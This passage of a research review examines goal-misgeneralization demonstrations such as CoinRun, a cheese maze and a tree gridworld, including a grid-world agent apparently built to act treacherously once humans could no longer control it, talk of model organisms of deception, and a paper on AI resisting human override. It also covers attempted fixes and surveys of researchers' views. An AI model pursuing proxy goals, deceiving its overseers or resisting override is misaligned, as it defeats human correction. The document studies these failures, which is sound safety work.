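A larger limitation is that the programmer supplied the agent's knowledge of when humans could control it, so the agent did not learn this from experience. The experiment therefore illustrates what an agent with such knowledge might do, but not whether ordinary training would produce that knowledge. CoinRun is better evidence about what training produces, because nobody told the agent there to run right.

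Readers disagreed about how much the small scale helped. One thought it valuable because a person could understand the whole design after a little study, and because a world made of numbers let people discuss powerful systems calmly. But even a small design has to be explained, and another reader could not tell from the write-up which parts the agent had learned and which the programmer had fixed in advance, so had trouble drawing any inference from it.

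In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, made a similar case for building what they called model organisms, which are models deliberately built to reproduce a form of misalignment so that people can study it. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence yet for the most concerning sources of existential risk, especially systems that trick their training process or their operators. By that standard, neither the game agents nor the grid-world agent had provided strong evidence of these risks, even in the view of people who were already worried.

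### Whether it helps to know which wrong goal

In his 2019 comment, Shah questioned one of Hubinger's two reasons, which was to learn which proxies networks tend to pick up. Shah thought that an agent could acquire so many different goals that ordinary training would almost inevitably lead to a wrong one, and that knowing which one was not very helpful. He thought such experiments were likely to produce unforeseen insights, but he expected other research to be more useful. He was more hopeful about finding particular scenarios in which a model optimised for the wrong thing, and he later led DeepMind's collection of such cases.

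Koch and colleagues made a point that serves as a reply, though they did not present it as one. Researchers who know which proxies agents tend to learn also know what to vary in training. In CoinRun, the team knew to vary the coin's position because they had seen the agent head right. Someone who knew only that the agent had some wrong goal might have varied the background colours, to no effect.

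The reply is weaker for complicated systems. In a footnote to his second post, Hubinger worried that a rich enough environment would contain more proxies than anyone could test, so a bad one might go unnoticed. In that case, a catalogue of proxies from small games would cover only part of the danger. The catalogue's value depends on whether agents favour the same sorts of proxy across many environments, and four environments are too few to tell.

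### Reading more into a small result than it shows

A reader commenting on the post about the treacherous agent recommended the CoinRun paper as earlier work "demonstrating mesa-optimization". Mesa-optimization is when a trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal, much as a chess program searches through moves. This is a stronger claim than goal misgeneralization, because an agent can run past a coin out of habit, without searching.

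Another reader objected, quoting the paper's disclaimer that "our work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". A third person, who believed they had written that sentence, said they now considered this a matter of definition, and that one could reasonably call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimizer. The sentence does not appear in the June 2021 version, where the researchers wrote only that they did not focus on learned optimizers.

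The confusion predated the paper. In 2019 Hubinger thought that a network's goal could fail to carry over only if the network did some internal search, and Shah disagreed. A commenter on Barnett's proposal asked why the search mattered, since the danger does not depend on it. If readers of a specialist forum could mistake CoinRun for evidence of internal search, a disclaimer inside the paper is a weak safeguard, though one exchange under a forum post cannot show how often people misread demonstrations.

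Experimenters can also mislead themselves. A team that had built and refined more than 20 test environments reported in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* that confounders are easy to overlook, such as conflicting instructions or features of the environment that nudge a model towards some action. These can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the set-up. The grid-world bug had a similar effect, although it was in the agent's code. Barnett's hand-written comparison agents guard against such mistakes by showing how an agent would behave if the favoured explanation were true and if it were false.

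Even a result that is sound in a small environment may not hold in a larger one. Turner and his co-authors checked this for a method that discourages an agent from causing damage by penalising it for changing how well it could pursue other, randomly generated goals. In earlier experiments on grids with dozens of states, the method had needed many such goals, and adding more reduced the damage without hurting performance. Their 2020 paper tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die, and found that a single random goal was enough. The results with four or eight goals surprised the researchers, who had expected the same pattern as in the small grids.

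Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on any departure from the initial state. It prevented damage well in levels where little moved by itself. When they added cells that appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. In those levels, they found that an agent using their own method disturbed less than half as many protected cells as an ordinary agent and earned slightly more reward. The central idea therefore still worked outside the toy grids, but the advice about how many goals to use did not hold, and the cruder penalty had looked better in a simple environment than it was.

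These experiments concern a remedy for reward misspecification, so they are only an analogy for CoinRun. They suggest that the failure itself is more likely to carry over than any detail, such as the effect of randomising 2% of coins. Koch and colleagues allowed that a better classification might eventually replace the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure.

### Building the thing one fears

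Another worry is that a demonstration might add to the danger. One reader asked the programmer of the treacherous agent whether the work was an early form of gain-of-function research. In biology, this means giving an organism a new ability, such as infecting a new host in the case of a virus, to learn how to recognise or block the change. The programmer thought such a toy demonstration was highly unlikely to make AI systems more capable, but the comparison made them hesitate, and they put the question to the forum in *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*.

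The post defines the AI equivalent as giving a system an ability that "no sane person" would want it to have, such as detecting whether it has been deployed in the real world. The programmer saw a problem with simply forbidding this, because testing a tool that finds dangerous abilities requires a system that has them. Without such systems, researchers would have to get their safety methods right the first time it mattered.

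The programmer also described how publication could cause harm without anyone intending it. Companies train code-writing models on public code, so a published toy environment could end up in their training data, and fragments of it might reappear in unrelated programs. Researchers might reduce this risk by confining such experiments to grid worlds and treating anything more complex, or anything that uses natural language, as suspect.

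One respondent in the discussion said that the comparison with biology depends on the function gained. Biologists worry about a few specific changes, such as easier transmission, but not about a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. The respondent suggested that training a general-purpose AI model to find unknown security flaws would be a clear case for concern.

The CoinRun demonstration looks harmless by this test, because the main agent gained no ability that agents could not already learn from the public benchmark. The treacherous agent is less clearly harmless, because its programmer deliberately gave it knowledge of when humans could control it. But that knowledge was only a rule about a grid coordinate, which would be useless to any other system.

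### Benefits and harms as the writers stated them

The documents differ in how much they say about possible harm.

| Document | Benefit claimed | Harm raised | Precaution proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2019 list | Learning which proxies networks favour; helping to make the case that the problem is real | None | None |
| jbkjr and Langosco, 2021 forum post | Convincing the wider field; a starting point for work in realistic settings | None | None |
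| Koch and colleagues, 2021 paper | Making the risk tangible; prompting research | An adversary might separate the agent's goal from the training objective | None |
| Treacherous-agent post, 2022 | Giving sceptics something concrete to discuss | None, until a reader raised gain of function | None |
| *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* | Testing safety methods and detectors before they are needed | Toy code might enter other models' training data | Possibly confining the work to grid worlds |

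The second and third rows are the most informative to compare because they concern the same experiments by the same team. The researchers mentioned misuse in the paper, under the heading "Broader Impact", but not in the forum post. The heading seems the most likely reason, since it prompts a writer to consider both sides, but other reasons are possible, since this is only one pair of documents. The gain-of-function worry also came up only after somebody asked. Researchers who write about a demonstration they believe in may not think of its dangers unprompted, so a missing warning is poor evidence that they weighed the danger and found it small.

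The two harms in the table also call for different precautions. Confining experiments to grid worlds limits what leaked code could do, but it does not protect against the adversary in the 2021 statement, who could have taken the general method from Hubinger's list two years before CoinRun. The paper added proof that the method works on a real network, along with code for a few games.

The researchers hoped that demonstrations would convince sceptics or prompt research, perhaps without realising how hard these benefits would be to check. None of them proposed a way to tell afterwards whether a demonstration had done either.

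## The research that followed

Langosco and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 28 May 2021. Over the next five years, other researchers tried to fix the failures it described, studied the internals of a maze agent and used the term "goal misgeneralization" in papers about language models. There is therefore some evidence that the paper prompted research, as the team had hoped. How much credit publication deserves depends partly on whether each group used the paper's environments, its definition or only its name for the failure. A group that downloads a trained network, for example, depends on the network's release far more than a group that mentions the paper in an introduction.

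### Three attempts at a repair

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the CoinRun failure with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary algorithm. Their agent first trained on the ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. It moved mainly right and stored images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward rules, "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person looked at a typical image for each rule and chose "get the coin". The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen rule in place of the game's own reward.

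The repaired agent collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, up from about 59% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rules, so that no human had to choose between them, collected it in 65.42%. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the wall indefinitely, the repaired agent turned back for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues called this a more than fourfold improvement. The margin over their crude baseline did grow that much (16.20 percentage points against 3.63), but the agent got the coin in only about a fifth more levels. They also presented the CoinRun problem as solved, although the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They gave no score for an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, so a reader cannot tell how many misses came from a wrong goal and how many from lava and monsters. Other groups cannot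 easily check the method while ACE remains proprietary.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the cheese maze instead. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size between experiments. They paused training partway through and gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, a description of the task and a sample of the agent's paths. 80% of the model's responses correctly stated that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location.

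The obvious remedy was to train with the cheese in more places. The researchers acknowledged this but imagined a designer who cannot change the training mazes or has no access to the true reward in new ones. They let the agent walk through mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training it on those walks, and asked GPT-4 which walk it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. A second network learned to predict these preferences. For the rest of training, back in the original mazes, the agent's reward was

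R_new = λ R_GPT + (1 − λ) R,

where R_GPT is the second network's prediction and R the original reward.

With λ = 1, the agent earned more reward in the test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes and about as much as before for the other three. With λ = 0.5, the benefit disappeared for regions smaller than size 4, apparently because GPT-4's occasional mild penalties had little effect compared with the original reward. The method made no difference when the cheese was always on a single square. It helped at sizes 7 and 9 but not at size 8, which suggests that chance contributed to the smaller differences.

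GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes the researchers gave it, but it correctly judged whether another walker had reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A supervisor that cannot do a task itself may therefore still be able to correct an agent doing it, at least when success is as easy to recognise as arriving at a square.

The last of the three attempts used CoinRun again. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on the ordinary game and a second agent, the expert, on the 2021 team's version with randomly placed coins. They ran the ordinary agent in 1,000 of the modified levels and let the expert choose the move whenever the ordinary agent seemed unsure. Under one of the rules for deciding this, the expert chose when the probability of the ordinary agent's most probable move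 fell below a threshold taken from training.

Even rare help improved the agent's performance. But the agent made most of its requests for help after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The researchers therefore added a program that detects unusual observations, and performance improved again.

Then they compared both approaches with an agent that asked for help at random. For the same amount of help, random requests clearly beat the rules based on uncertainty and did about as well as the detector. The random agent probably asked earlier in the level, when the expert could still guide it to the coin. So the agent benefited from letting an expert with the right goal make some of its moves, but the experiment gives no evidence that recognising an unfamiliar situation helped.

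Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to find out how much better a request rule could be. One received the game's picture and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the ordinary agent's internal state. It called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1% against 13.4%), and its calls came mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent does not represent the coin internally, which fits the evidence that the coin hardly influenced where such agents went. However, the internal state came from the network's second-to-last layer, where training was unlikely to preserve information irrelevant to the next move, so earlier layers might still represent the coin.

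All three repairs supplied information about the goal that the training levels had left out. Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose between two images, Nait El Barj and Sautory told GPT-4 in writing that the mouse should reach the cheese, and Trinh and colleagues used an expert trained on the right levels. If ambiguity in the training reward causes the failure, as Koch and colleagues argued, some such addition is hard to avoid. ACE needed the least human input, a single choice, but it also needed images from the new levels, which a designer who hasn't anticipated the change won't have. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that letting an adversary choose the training levels can also help.

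### Inside the maze agent

Mini and colleagues used the 2021 team's agents instead of training their own. Of that team's 15 maze networks, each trained with the cheese confined to a block of a different size, they mainly studied the one with the five-by-five block. They chose it because it showed the failure, was large enough to be hard to understand (3.5 million parameters) and behaved in ways that people could easily follow on screen.

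Such a network uses a series of layers to turn a picture of a maze into a move. About halfway through, this one has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around the maze and found 11 channels in which the high values followed it.

To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This changed the agent's most probable move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when its cheese was elsewhere. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly by registering where the cheese was, though they also had some other effect.

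Next, the researchers raised a single number in one channel to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer toward spots far from its usual route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese steered it more effectively than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

Some results had no simple explanation. Subtracting the difference that cheese made to the network's activity reduced the agent's tendency to go for the cheese, but adding the same difference had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

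Koch and colleagues hoped researchers might one day verify properties of a trained model by inspecting its internals. Mini and colleagues made some progress towards this, but they already knew from the agent's behaviour to look for the cheese. Inspection is harder for someone who doesn't know which goals to look for. The intended goal may also be missing from what they inspect, as Trinh and colleagues found no trace of the coin in the CoinRun agent's final layers. The cheese moved around within its block during training, so following it helped the maze agent earn reward. An agent whose coin never moved gained nothing by tracking it, so an inspector may find no representation of the intended goal.

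Someone could also use the edits to redirect an agent, but they would need write access to the network, and anyone with that access could already retrain or replace the agent.

### A rebuilt tree world

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* included an environment in which nobody moves a coin or a cheese. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid earns one point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear more slowly when few are left. With n trees standing, the chance that a new one appears is

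r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

where r_min is one in a million, r_max is 0.3 and n_max is 10. By this formula the chance is about 22% per step with five trees and 9% with one. An agent that clears the grid will wait a million steps on average for the next tree.

The intended goal is to chop trees sustainably. Early in training, the agent is too clumsy to run short of trees even when it chops as fast as it can, so "chop quickly" earns the same reward as the intended goal. As the agent becomes more skilful, it thins out the trees and causes its own distribution shift. It then gets very little reward for a long time before it learns to chop more slowly. This partly answers the complaint that the demonstrations depend on an experimenter changing the environment after training, although a designer still had to choose the rule for how trees regrow.

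In May and June 2024, a student on an AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact rebuilt this environment and described the work in *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*. DeepMind had released no code for it, so the student started from the published description and Langosco and colleagues' released code, and wrote the game in C++, a programming language new to the student. After about an hour on an ordinary processor, an agent had taken roughly 100,000 steps and was learning to chop trees.

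The student had not yet reproduced the misgeneralization. That would need a longer run, planned for 30 hours on a rented V100 graphics processor at about £45. So the project shows that one beginner could build the environment cheaply, but it doesn't replicate DeepMind's result. Even a successful run would be a variation on the experiment, because the student used richer graphics and a different learning algorithm.

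Much of the work went into making old software packages run together. For a small project like this, the researcher's time costs far more than the £45. Working code would save both researchers and adversaries time that a description would not.

### From mazes to language agents

In 2023, Dorn and colleagues wrote that few works had focused on goal misgeneralization, although researchers had analyzed many examples of misspecified goals. A year later, Nait El Barj and Sautory also described research on goal misgeneralization as slower and suggested three reasons. People can detect the failure only by testing an agent far from its training conditions. The problem seemed less urgent than reward misspecification because they expected it to matter more once AI systems took on more complex tasks. Researchers also had no agreed way to say which unintended goal a system was pursuing.

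Brown and Young (2026) took up that last difficulty in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others learned a first goal and then a second. The researchers then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs and recorded which it reached first.

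They asked whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. If object A has score s_A and object B has score s_B, the model predicts that the agent will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two objects with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an object that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. After fitting the scores on some pairs, the researchers correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never rewarded them for choosing between such pairs.

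In one maze experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas in the 2021 gem maze the agent mostly chose by colour. Both results can be right because the experiments used different objects and mazes, but the disagreement gives us less reason to expect agents to favour the same proxies from one small environment to the next.

Brown and Young also found that preferences learned in the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When both goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have. The order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences. To predict such effects from an agent's training history, the researchers simulated how a few numbers representing its preferences would change during training, which is much simpler than simulating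 a whole network. This is the closest later research has come to the account of learned proxies that Koch and colleagues wanted.

Brown and Young connect their question to the largest current systems because companies train language models in several stages, some of them meant to shape the model's values. If early goals persist there too, the final stage of training might not fully replace them. However, their own evidence comes from agents in 8-by-8 mazes, and they say the field still lacks a principled understanding of how agents generalise from their training history.

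Researchers have even less evidence about language models that act on a user's behalf. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers whether existing training methods would catch a wrong goal. One such method uses a second model to grade each step of an agent's reasoning. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check steps one at a time. The review finds no demonstration that this method detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long task, in which every step may look reasonable.

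The same review also shows how loosely the term is now used. It warns that feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct instead of completing the task, and it puts this problem under a heading that combines goal misgeneralization with the gaming of a flawed metric. In Koch and colleagues' terms, this is reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because more varied training does not help if the reward is wrong everywhere.

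### Where the name and the example went

Some writers accepted the definition without building on it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the distinction between capability failures and goal failures and calls it sensible, but states that the work did not start from it. Such a citation counts towards the original paper's total, even though the citing researchers have explicitly ruled out the influence a reader might infer.

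Other papers used the experiments as evidence for an argument. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a way to govern advanced AI systems, describes CoinRun, the keys-and-chests maze, and a DeepMind example in which Gopher, a language model evaluating arithmetic expressions, asked the user questions even though it already had every value it needed. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about why an AI system might resist human override, uses the demonstrations to support the premise that even with a benign goal, an agent will not reliably do what people meant. The experiments support only the weaker claim that this can happen, and they involve coins and cheese, whereas the paper's argument is about goals for human welfare.

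The CoinRun story also appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written largely for policymakers, as an example of how a system may draw the wrong lesson from training. The report says the agent ignored the coin and went to where the coin used to be. This is a fair summary for a general reader, but it leaves out the coins that such agents collected by accident, so readers will probably think the failure was worse than it was.

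Papers on language models still cite the demonstrations. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that such models give, cites both the original paper and DeepMind's. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) cites the original, and *The Memory Trap* (2026), on language agents that overgeneralise from harmless interactions, cites DeepMind's. These citations show that the work was still known five years later, but not whether any of the new experiments depended on it.

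### How much of this the demonstrations caused

The follow-up work is hard to count. The term "goal misgeneralization" dates only from 2022, so a search for it will miss earlier work on the same problem and make the later growth look steeper than it was. Reference lists also contain errors. Nait El Barj and Sautory discuss DeepMind's paper in their text, but their bibliography gives it different co-authors, a different title and a journal, so an automatic count would probably miss it.

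Even a perfect count would measure how much the paper was used, but publication deserves credit only for research that would not have happened without it. DeepMind's paper, a good test of this, appeared on 4 October 2022, about 16 months after the original, and repeated the CoinRun experiment. But Rohin Shah, its lead author, had been interested in such experiments since 2019, and his team might well have produced a collection of examples anyway. In that case, the 2021 paper made research on the subject happen about a year sooner and gave DeepMind's researchers one more example.

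Many of the people who followed up were already committed to AI safety. Two members of Mini's team had support from an AI safety mentorship programme, and the student who rebuilt the tree world had enrolled in a course on alignment. They would probably have worked on some safety problem anyway, so publication may have changed only which problem they chose. If so, the benefit is the value of the new project minus the value of the one it replaced. The broader-impact statement referred only to sparking research, which could mean either adding researchers or redirecting existing ones. Interest in AI safety also grew as language models improved, which would have increased the number of papers on goal misgeneralization even without the experiment that moved the coin.

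A useful comparison would need a similar problem that had the same early publicity but no demonstration. Hubinger's list of 2019 offers candidates, since he proposed five experiments on the same day to the same readers. Let G be the number of papers per year on goal misgeneralization and C the number on another problem from the list that nobody had demonstrated by a given year. An estimate of the demonstration's effect is

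(G_after − G_before) − (C_after − C_before).

Suppose G rose from 1 to 20 and C from 1 to 12. General interest in the field would then account for 11 of the 19 extra papers on goal misgeneralization, and the demonstration for the other 8. That estimate of the demonstration's effect would still be somewhat high. Hubinger said he most wanted to see this experiment, so it might have drawn more research than the others anyway. With only five proposals, one popular topic could also skew the result. It would help to ask the follow-up researchers what else they had planned to work on, and to check their answers against dated grant applications.

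The causal link is easier to trace for the material the team released. Mini and colleagues studied particular networks from that release, so their exact study could not have happened without it. Trinh and colleagues ran their test on the team's modified version of CoinRun. If the 2021 researchers had published only a description and a few videos, both groups would have had to rebuild the experiment or choose another. Judging by the student's experience with the tree world, this might have taken a beginner several weeks and an established laboratory much less time. The code and networks therefore made some follow-up work easier, probably most of all for people with little time or money.

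## Surveys and interviews on what persuades researchers

A researcher can cite the CoinRun experiment without finding the risk any more real. Testing whether demonstrations make the risk more tangible would require showing clips of a failure to some researchers, chosen at random, giving others a written description of the same failure, and comparing what the two groups then believed. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with researchers, their ratings of essays, and experiments in which people answered questions before and after reading a text.

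### Researchers who asked for examples

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated the argument with an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Fifty-five people called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did.

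Reinforcement learning researchers, whose field is closest to the CoinRun work, were among the more receptive. About 30% of them never called the argument valid, compared with about 60% of computer vision researchers, though each group had fewer than 20 people. This fits Koch and colleagues' guess that specialists in their own area might already know such failures were possible. There are more people to persuade in other areas, but they are also less likely to come across a demonstration.

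Some interviewees who did not want to work on the problem told Gates that they would first need examples of the risk in current systems. This is the most direct support for publishing demonstrations in any of the interviews or surveys. But Koch and colleagues had posted such an example about nine months earlier. These researchers may not have heard of it, since only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Or they may have known of it and not thought a game counted.

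The interviewees' objections also suggest how far a demonstration with a game agent could persuade them. Some said that nobody would give a powerful system an objective that caused such trouble. CoinRun is a fairly good counterexample, because the agent failed even though its reward was flawless. Others expected testing to catch the problem before release, and they could cite CoinRun too, since the researchers exposed the failure just by moving the coin. A demonstration would do little to persuade the 22% who thought that humanity would never build an AI system able to do all human jobs.

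Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 reported any new action in their work. Of the 13 people who had expressed interest in long-term safety research during the interviews, 11 answered the follow-up and none reported a new action. Stated interest was therefore a poor predictor of action. Gates had no comparison group, and "a lasting effect" could include becoming more sceptical. Gates also tended not to ask about safety work when someone had rejected the arguments, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many researchers in general would consider it.

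### Ratings of essays and talks

Later in 2022, Gates and Burns gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, drawn at random from authors at three large conferences, for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. The opening posts of a series by Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last.

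In their written answers, readers repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and realism instead of speculation. They also disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears. An experiment with a trained network seems suited to such readers, but none of them rated one because all eight items were essays or talks.

Several features of the study weaken the ranking. Everyone went through the items in the same order over about three and a half hours, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts. The readers knew who had written each piece. Second place went to a talk by Gates, who also ran the study. Its average liking score was 5.4 against Steinhardt's 5.7, and a commenter calculated that a gap of that size would arise by chance about 29% of the time if readers liked the two equally.

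Another commenter noticed that some of the popular pieces were less direct about catastrophe, and suggested asking readers how much each piece had changed their views. The ratings alone don't show whether an essay was persuasive, because readers may like an essay that barely challenges what they already think.

### An experiment with four texts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to measuring persuasion. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four texts assigned at random and rated the statements again. The texts were:

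- a summary of fears about misaligned AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher;
- a well-known warning by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies;
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it did not mention existential risk.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field could not distinguish the shift from chance. The vivid scenario and the baseline article produced similar responses, and readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One respondent complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A demonstration would at least provide evidence, so a vivid experiment would not necessarily have as weak an effect as a vivid story.

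The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups as

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations, and the study should detect it four times out of five. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly, which makes d about 0.85. For the statement about overstated risks, that is a difference of one full point on a five-point scale. Field could do somewhat better than this by using each person's earlier answers, but a text that moved its readers by a third of a point would probably have escaped notice.

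Field also asked how well the respondents knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
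| Coherent extrapolated volition: aiming for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

In the abstract, Field describes the 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence at all, which understates their familiarity with it. Still, most did not know the idea well, and those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, publishing clear examples might reduce it.

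The correlation is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would be both familiar with the ideas and worried. Field did not ask about goal misgeneralization, so the survey does not show how many researchers knew of the demonstrations.

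### Changes in expert opinion since 2016

Larger surveys can show whether researchers as a group have become more worried. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who have published AI papers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, had a 10% response rate and analysed 1,580 responses.

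In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The average rose much less, from 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a modest number of them move from 5% to 10%.

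These figures cannot show why opinion changed. Different people answered each time, and AI systems became far more capable between surveys. Researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, which Field cites as a significant influence on researchers' views. Even if demonstrations with a few game agents also changed opinion, their effect could not be detected alongside a shift that large.

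The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the passing of time. In the latest survey, researchers' median estimate was 2042 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Portfolio also notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Their opinions may matter most for how companies build the largest systems.

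### Experiments with the public

Members of the public seem easier to persuade than Field's experts. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard University, where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who said they had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

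The pattern suggests that arguments work best on newcomers, while the 2021 demonstrations were aimed at people who already knew a lot about machine learning. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers, and there was no comparison group. People also reported their earlier familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed how much they thought they had known.

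How a study measures persuasion can greatly affect its results. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then reported that their concern had increased. Asking people whether a text changed their mind encourages them to say that it did. Politeness is less likely to affect the results when a study compares answers given before and after, as Field's did.

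*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment and a larger sample of 815 Americans. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without descriptions of the systems in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views on matters such as the loss of human control. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of severe dangers, and their views shifted substantially.

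Lay readers, at least in a single sitting, may find "the agent wants to reach the wall" no more alarming than "the agent moves right". This has some bearing on how researchers write up a demonstration, and on whether they should speak of a network's "goal". The result for the warning articles shows that reading can change opinions, but those articles gave general warnings, so they offer no evidence that an example would work better.

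*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, in which risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. The paper uses "concrete" to mean harms close to everyday life, and its messages differed in subject as well as in vividness. The result therefore cannot show whether a concrete example of misaligned goals would persuade people better than an abstract account of the same problem. If anything, it counts against using CoinRun to persuade people, since that example is concrete but has nothing to do with jobs or children.

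A student survey in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) comes closer in design. It asked participants to rate their concern about 12 named kinds of risk and then judge ten specific applications corresponding to them. The researchers expected the two sets of answers to differ because earlier work had found that people judge concrete situations differently from abstract descriptions. Even so, a questionnaire scenario only describes something that might happen, unlike the behavior actually observed in CoinRun.

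There is less evidence on what persuades policymakers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) surveys how its respondents weigh AI's risks, including loss of control, against the strategic need to use it, but does not test which messages would change their views.

### Whether a cartoon failure makes the concern look trivial

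A demonstration could also backfire. Someone who hears that AI may cause a catastrophe and then sees a cartoon character run past a coin may conclude that this is the best evidence the worried researchers have. Neel Nanda valued the humour in the CoastRunners clip, but humour may also make it harder for people to take the danger seriously.

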